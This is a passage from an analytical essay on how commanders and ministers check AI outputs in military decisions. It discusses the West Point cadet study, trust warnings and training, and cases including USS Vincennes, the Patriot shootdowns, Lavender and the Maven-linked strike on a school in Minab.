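The curve is real, but it measures whether people switched to the AI's advice, and a person who switches to correct advice is using the AI well. Among people with the least confidence in their own ability at the task, accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This supports the idea that a strong background helps people use advice well, but it doesn't show that the AI caused people with a moderate background to make more mistakes.

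The researchers also measured people's background rather than assigning it, so people who knew a lot about AI may have differed in other ways. Very few participants were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of some 9,000 answered both factual questions correctly. The peak of the curve was close to the average participant, so "a little knowledge" was roughly what an ordinary adult had picked up by 2022. Still, the results give reason not to assume that a short introduction to AI will make a minister more careful, because it could move someone from the wary end of the curve to the peak.

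### The West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared these future officers with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
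| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, when the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

(The study's summary tables put overall switching at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about double the rates by type of adviser, so the comparison between the groups is safer to use than the exact percentages.)

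The cadets paid attention to whether the adviser had been tested, and the public barely did. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group. The cadets' response is encouraging for anyone who wants decision-makers to rely on accreditation, since it suggests that a short statement about testing can change some people's behaviour. However, the researchers had made the advisers' accuracy random, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets responded to a claim about reliability that they couldn't check, which is sensible if testers are honest and strict, but means a weak certificate could mislead them.

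Cadets also followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. There were two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The gap is larger when only those cases are counted. If people did as well in the test as in practice, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 11% of them (8.3 / 77) and the public in about 35% (18.2 / 52).

The figures in the last row, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, are harder to interpret. About half of the advice was right, so they imply that both groups failed to adopt around nine out of ten pieces of right advice. Such a high rate would be surprising, but the study's counting method probably explains it. The study counts people as following advice only if they switched to match it. Its total of 516 rounds for the cadets is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including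 those in which the AI agreed with them (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The figures therefore probably count a cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI agree and kept it as having rejected the advice. If so, the study doesn't establish whether cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept a good correction, or whether they were better at telling good advice from bad rather than just less likely to change their minds.

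### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets' skill at the task could also explain it, since a cadet who has clearly seen the shape of a wing can ignore bad advice about it without knowing anything about AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

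The two surveys were also three years apart. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar and their mistakes well known. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. This is plausible for the task but less so for attitudes to AI, particularly among students. The cadets were also more often male (72%, against 43% of the public), and all had chosen a military career and passed a selective admissions process.

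Knowledge of AI does not appear to explain the result. The cadets scored much higher on AI background, at 0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers took account of background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex together, being at West Point was the only factor that made a significant difference to how often people followed wrong advice. The cadets may have followed it less often because of their training in making decisions under pressure, because they tried harder, or because of the kind of person who applies to West Point.

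General distrust of AI does not explain why the cadets resisted bad advice. They trusted AI slightly more than the public did (0.61 against 0.59), though they were more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than people. A leader can be enthusiastic about AI and still reject a particular output.

Results from 22-year-old cadets may not apply to cabinet ministers. Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds resembles the work of a junior operator, who can see and check the evidence, whereas a minister sees only a conclusion. Age and rank might bring better judgement, or the reluctance to take advice that Logg and colleagues found in security professionals. The cadets also took little advice from either kind of adviser, but this served them well because they were good at the task. The professionals were similarly reluctant but no more accurate than the public.

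### When a system is nearly always right

Experience with a system should help people judge it, but they rarely see a reliable system fail, so they have little reason to keep looking for mistakes. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

An agency can still be better off with the more accurate system, even if its users catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 reports and its users catch 4, while another makes 100 and its more alert users catch 80. The first system lets through 6 mistakes, compared with 20 for the second. But its users miss 60% of its mistakes instead of 20%, so the agency can't count on them to catch a serious one. If mistakes are more common in unusual cases, and unusual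 cases are the ones that lead to military action, those 6 mistakes could still do more harm than the other system's 20.

A long run of success can also mislead a careful person. A commander who has acted on 50 correct reports can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 6% (by the rule of three), but is likely to feel much surer than that.

Experience is more useful when it shows people where a system fails. One signals intelligence collector told Dorton and Harper about a tool that was good at drawing attention to signals but poor at classifying them. The collector used it for the first task and compensated for its weakness at the second. This is calibrated trust, but it is one story out of nine and comes from someone who worked with the tool directly. Four of the nine stories were about gaining trust in a tool, and colleagues' endorsements played a part in two of those.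 Ministers probably come to trust a system most often through endorsements, whose value depends on the colleagues' own experience.

### "The system can make mistakes"

The easiest way to keep people alert is to put a warning on the screen. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that tries to show such warnings at the right moment. It estimates the user's trust on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly from whether the user accepts its answers, and compares this with a running score of its own trustworthiness on the same scale. If trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the screen displays "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." If trust is too low by the same margin, it displays a message encouraging the user to rely on the system.

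Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, while a researcher secretly introduced faults into some of its answers. The session logs cover 144 steps. When the user trusted the system too much and the warning appeared on its own, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. The faults also left trust unchanged in 16 of 25 cases.

The test is small and has no comparison group, and Ding and colleagues say that their results describe the system rather than its users. The system's measure of excessive trust is also doubtful, because every session began with a trustworthiness score of 0.925, taken from the language model's mark on a general knowledge test, which the researcher then adjusted by judgement. Still, the result is not surprising. A warning that the system can make mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it gives users no reason to doubt one answer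 more than another. Users may also have stopped noticing the messages, since 72% of the steps met the chatbot's thresholds for a message.

The label in the West Point study was just as short but told people which adviser had been tested, and the cadets responded to it. It had much less effect on the public. Even in the full sample of 9,000, calling the AI well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. A warning in an intelligence report is therefore most likely to work if it describes a fault relevant to the judgement and tells the reader what to do about it. For example, a report could tell a commander, "This software often misreads handwritten manifests. Ask whether anyone has checked the original."

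### More trust or better trust

A political declaration on military AI urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems, so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Hughes and colleagues recommended training for British decision-makers, and Balis and O'Neill wanted commanders to have both training and experience.

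Training can raise or lower how often people follow a system's outputs overall, or it can widen the gap between how often they follow right outputs and how often they follow wrong ones. Only a wider gap shows that people have become better at telling the two apart. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates the difference with an experiment on ways of displaying advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With one display, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice, a gap of 11.6 points. With a richer display, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%, a gap of 12.8 points. They relied on the AI more but were hardly any better at spotting its mistakes.

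The richer display still raised the share of cases in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice from 62% to 67%, but only because most of the advice was right. If the AI had been right only 25% of the time, the same habits would have lowered that share from 50% to 46%. Likewise, whether training that raises trust helps or does harm depends on how good the system is.

Encouraging people to rely on a machine can still be justified. The participants who abandoned the better model in the 2015 studies would have earned more if someone had persuaded them to keep using it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. An agency with strong evidence that its analysts neglect a good tool could reasonably let them modify it. Such evidence would be a poor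 reason to teach ministers to trust AI in general, because they will meet many systems of very different quality.

General lessons about AI have had disappointing results. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training scored higher on AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4). Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups (0.43 and 0.37 points), perhaps because both had heard about AI's limitations. A change in trust, in either direction, does not show that people have become more accurate. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether an AI literacy lesson helped people who were ranking items for survival with an assistant's advice. The lesson had no detectable effect on the accuracy of their final rankings, but the quality of their own first rankings did predict that accuracy.

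The assistant in that experiment gave worse advice when it repeated more of the user's mistakes. Likewise, if a minister tells a chatbot what the government suspects and then asks for its assessment, the chatbot could repeat the suspicion and the minister could count that as support. A course can teach a specific habit to guard against this, such as asking the question before revealing a view, which is more useful than a general reminder to be critical.

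Knowing the subject seems to help more reliably than knowing about AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring. When the AI made a wrong suggestion without explaining it, experienced tutors went wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for other people. This advantage was modest, and it disappeared when the AI explained its reasoning in prose. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also reports that people without expertise in a task tend to rely too heavily on AI, especially when the task is complex. These findings suggest that a commander could benefit more from an hour learning how smugglers disguise cargo than from an hour learning about neural networks.

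The most promising kind of training is practice on the decisions people will face, followed by the right answers. An instructor could give a minister 30 past reports, some of them based on wrong AI outputs, ask in each case whether to act, wait or request a check, and then reveal what was true. In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, people with explanations did better when they also learned the right answers, which gives this idea some support. But participants in the 2015 studies also saw the right answers, and they turned against the better forecaster. An instructor should therefore state the expected number of mistakes beforehand and compare the AI's total with that of analysts working without it, so that the minister doesn't reject the AI over one bad mistake. Nobody in these studies tried that combination on senior decision-makers, so it is a reasonable but unproven approach.

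The success of warnings and training is difficult to measure. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, write that researchers still have no definitive, objective measure of trust calibration. They propose subtracting the total benefit of the decisions people made from the total benefit the best possible decisions would have brought. The difference is the benefit lost by trusting the wrong opinions, and it can only be calculated once the outcomes are known. They are known in a training exercise that uses old cases, but often not for a minister's real decisions.

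West Point could run a better test of its AI course. It could randomly assign half of a year's cadets to take the course in the autumn and half in the spring, then test them all at Christmas on cases where the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Both halves would have been selected the same way and had the same military training and exposure to the news. If the cadets who had taken the course followed fewer of the AI's wrong outputs than the others did, but just as many of its right ones, the course would have made their trust more accurate. If they followed fewer of both, it would only have made them more cautious.

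## Whether people check the output when time is short

In the West Point experiment, cadets had at most ten seconds to identify an aircraft, but no lives depended on their answers. Real operations add danger, fatigue and superiors who want a decision. CSET describes research showing that people under high stress generally trust a machine's recommendations too much. Military history includes examples of this, and one famous example of people acting against correct data. The evidence comes mostly from accident investigations and journalism, which cover failures far more thoroughly than successful operations, so it can show how checking breaks down but not how often.

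### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship. They were already fighting Iranian boats, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. It concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role in the incident.

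Researchers describe the mistake in different ways. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study, that the crew did not seem to recognise the correct information. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues write that the crew "rejected this output" and present the case as an example of algorithm aversion. The 2024 description fits the investigation better. People who report that an aircraft is descending when their screen shows it climbing have probably misread the screen. Telling them to trust Aegis more would not help if they believe they are reporting what it shows.

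The operators on the Vincennes had the altitude readings in front of them, but the captain, much like a minister, acted on what other people said the system showed. A minister can usually ask a second person to read the figure again, but the captain had almost no time to do so.

### The Patriot batteries

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system misclassified two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and its operators shot them down, killing three people. Kahn and colleagues report that in at least some of that year's Patriot incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person's approval to fire, and a person gave it.

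The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The operators had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat and had covered too little about spotting false alarms. The inquiry also found that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A short delay might therefore have saved the crew even if nobody had checked the classification.

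The Army's 2002 guidance had already made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot system. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software, and other critics said that the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. The default made sense against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to respond. But the board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties around some 60 Patriot units, while Iraq fired only a handful of missiles at the areas they defended. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to get one shot down eventually.

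Ministers and operators differ most in the time pressure they face. The operator had a minute and a screen showing an incoming missile, while the people who chose the default mode and the training had months and were not under attack. Senior decision-makers largely determine in advance how much checking an operator will be able to do.

The Navy had taken the opposite approach to the Army. It assigned several sailors to identify each radar contact and taught them that the equipment could be wrong, but the Vincennes disaster still happened. Both services have also used these systems successfully for decades, so a few accidents can't show which approach is safer.

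### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's military used two AI systems to recommend targets in Gaza. Gospel mainly suggested buildings, and Lavender suggested people it rated as likely members of armed groups. Intelligence officers reviewed the suggestions before commanders approved strikes. These officers were further from danger than an air defence crew, but they worked much more closely with the data than a minister would.

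In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong, and that they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently.

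Kahn and colleagues disagree with Abraham in the West Point study. In a footnote that relies on later reporting, they write that the claim about checks lasting seconds "was likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. One footnote in a paper on another subject doesn't settle the dispute. Israel has not published records of how long reviews took, and practice may have varied between units and over time. Both accounts, however, place the decision about acceptable error above the person doing the checking, since Abraham's sources say senior officers adopted the system knowing its error rate.

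The reported figures give an idea of how long proper checking would have taken. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or a little over 15 eight-hour days for a team of 50. That is a lot of work, but a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. A check that only confirmed the target was a man would miss every civilian man among them.

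### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System identifies potential targets and helps American staff rank them, match them with weapons and fuel, and plan the strikes within one program, while language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise relevant documents, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. According to figures from the journalist Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, and adding language models raised the number of targets it could process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000.

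O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The best-known evidence of time saved predates the war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003.

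The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 measures labour, not accuracy, and the people no longer needed include some who might have noticed a mistake. In a day of 12-hour shifts, 2,000 people could spend 24 person-hours on each of 1,000 targets, while 20 people could spend about 14 minutes on each. These figures don't estimate how long reviews took in the war, because Central Command had a larger staff and had prepared many targets beforehand. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

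The Pentagon also hasn't published an error rate for the strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased after the technology arrived, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. Other changes, such as looser rules or more strikes, can cause an increase like this, so the analysis doesn't prove that AI made targeting worse, but it is a reason not to assume that AI made targeting better.

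There are also few specific rules for checking AI output. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources on the Chinese ship incident said the military has no standardised joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying and selecting targets. The Pentagon does have general principles, which Schuler summarises as requiring AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, with staff exercising appropriate judgement. But "appropriate judgement" doesn't specify which records a targeting officer should open or how old an image can be. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that projects don't always follow the existing guidelines closely. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control, according to *AI military targeting may move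 faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor notes that the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, though several news organisations had cited officials who confirmed American involvement.

The school had once been part of an adjacent Iranian military base. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*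 summarises the Los Angeles Times investigation that reported these details.

People still disagree about AI's part in the strike. Defense One argues that Maven let targeting move faster than humans could validate it. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts. They say the base probably came from a target list compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. The outdated database entry is the best-supported cause. Nobody has published evidence that Maven selected the school, or that the same staff working more slowly from the same database would have spared the school.

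A reviewer who compared the strike's coordinates with the database would have found that they matched. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have needed a source that didn't depend on the old entry, such as a recent satellite image or an internet search. According to Albergotti, the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

Lack of time is also a poor excuse for this mistake, because the building could not move and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. American doctrine includes an optional process for vetting the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this process on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone carried out the vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.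 He also described targeting as a neglected career and said it was already hard to find people for the work in 2017. The military arguably had enough time but too few trained people and connected databases.

### When waiting does less harm

Suppose an output has a probability *p* of being right, and acting on a wrong one does harm *F*. A check would catch a share *c* of the wrong outputs and never reject a right one. If the output is right, the delay does an average harm *D*, because the target may escape or attack first. Acting at once has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Waiting has an expected harm of *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) × *F*. Acting on the unchecked output is therefore worse when

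(1 − *p*) × *c* × *F* > *p* × *D*.

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the harm the delay causes. In the table, *p* is 90%, *c* is 80% and *F* is 100. The values of *D* are invented, on the assumption that letting a real threat get away also does 100 units of harm.

| Target | Chance that delay loses it | Expected harm of acting at once | Expected harm of waiting |
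|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0% | 10 | 2 |
| Cargo ship that a warship is shadowing | 2% | 10 | 3.8 |
| Mobile missile launcher | 50% | 10 | 47 |

The same output justifies striking the launcher immediately but waiting on the ship and the building. The choice also depends on how sure the commander is. If the chance that the launcher is real were only 40%, the expected harm would be 60 from striking at once and 32 from waiting.

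Waiting for a check is worthwhile only if the check catches enough errors. If it caught 10% of errors instead of 80%, the expected harm of waiting for the ship would rise to 10.8, slightly more than the expected harm of acting at once. A hurried check that finds almost nothing wastes time and may give the commander false confidence, because someone has officially reviewed the target.

Commanders won't know these numbers precisely, but they can ask how long a check would take, what it would compare the output with, and what they would lose in the meantime. A minister who approves an operation can ask the same questions and usually has more time to do so.

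### What to do with the time saved

The case for faster decisions is strong when an enemy is about to fire. The Jerusalem Post reports that officials also worry about one day fighting China or another adversary with better technology. Slow processes don't guarantee accuracy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and an American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, even though Western militaries had large staffs and rigorous procedures.

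Faster analysis can leave more time for checking. If a launcher will move in an hour, analysts who need 50 minutes to find it have ten minutes left to check the result, but if software finds it in five minutes, they have 55. Software that cuts ten hours of work to one minute still saves about 95% of the time if a half-hour check follows. Checking removes the benefit only when it takes nearly as long as the original work, or when the enemy leaves no time for it. Software could also do some of the checking, for example by comparing old and new satellite images or looking for schools on public maps.

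But commanders may use the time to strike more targets instead. Feldstein told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. By then, choosing and checking targets better was probably worth more than finding them faster.

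Senior decision-makers can decide before an operation, when they aren't short of time, which outputs people must check. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) recommends that commanders specify when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use AI decision-support systems. Commanders could, for instance, require a recent image for every fixed target but allow air defence crews to fire on an incoming missile without further checks.

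### Who takes the blame

How carefully people check depends partly on what they expect to happen to them if they are wrong. The West Point study cites psychological research that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which ought to make an officer hesitate before a strike. In air defence, however, an officer can have more to fear from holding fire. After an Iraqi jet hit the American ship USS Stark in 1987, killing 37 sailors, the Navy removed the ship's captain from command for failing to defend it, as every captain in the Gulf the following year would have known.

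Software can add to the pressure to approve its recommendations. Operators who follow a wrong recommendation can point to the system, but if they overrule a correct one, they have to explain the decision alone.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she argues, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Kahn and colleagues recount an extreme civilian example, the British Post Office scandal, in which 736 people who ran local post offices were wrongfully prosecuted because others believed a faulty accounting system over them.

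Blaming the nearest person also does not fix the cause. If the Army had only disciplined the Patriot operators, their replacements would have had the same default mode, training and displays. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the main technical risks come from design, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. That is mostly right about the software, but commanders can still change the staffing, pace and default settings. In the Minab case, blaming either AI or the analysts overlooks whoever left the databases unconnected. Congress's auditors reported long-standing deficiencies in the target database in 2020, and its replacement is years late.

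A person who could have checked the output and didn't should still answer for it. A fair inquiry would establish whether they had the time, information and authority to stop the action. If they didn't, responsibility belongs with whoever set those conditions. To make such an inquiry possible, a military could record who checked each target, what they consulted and how long they had. It should also count how often reviewers reject a target because, as with tests of AI systems, a review that passes everything may mean little.

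Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a military that doesn't assess the results can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Yet the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) observes that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for grave civilian harm. Checking the results afterwards would not have delayed the first day's strikes, and it could have improved later ones.
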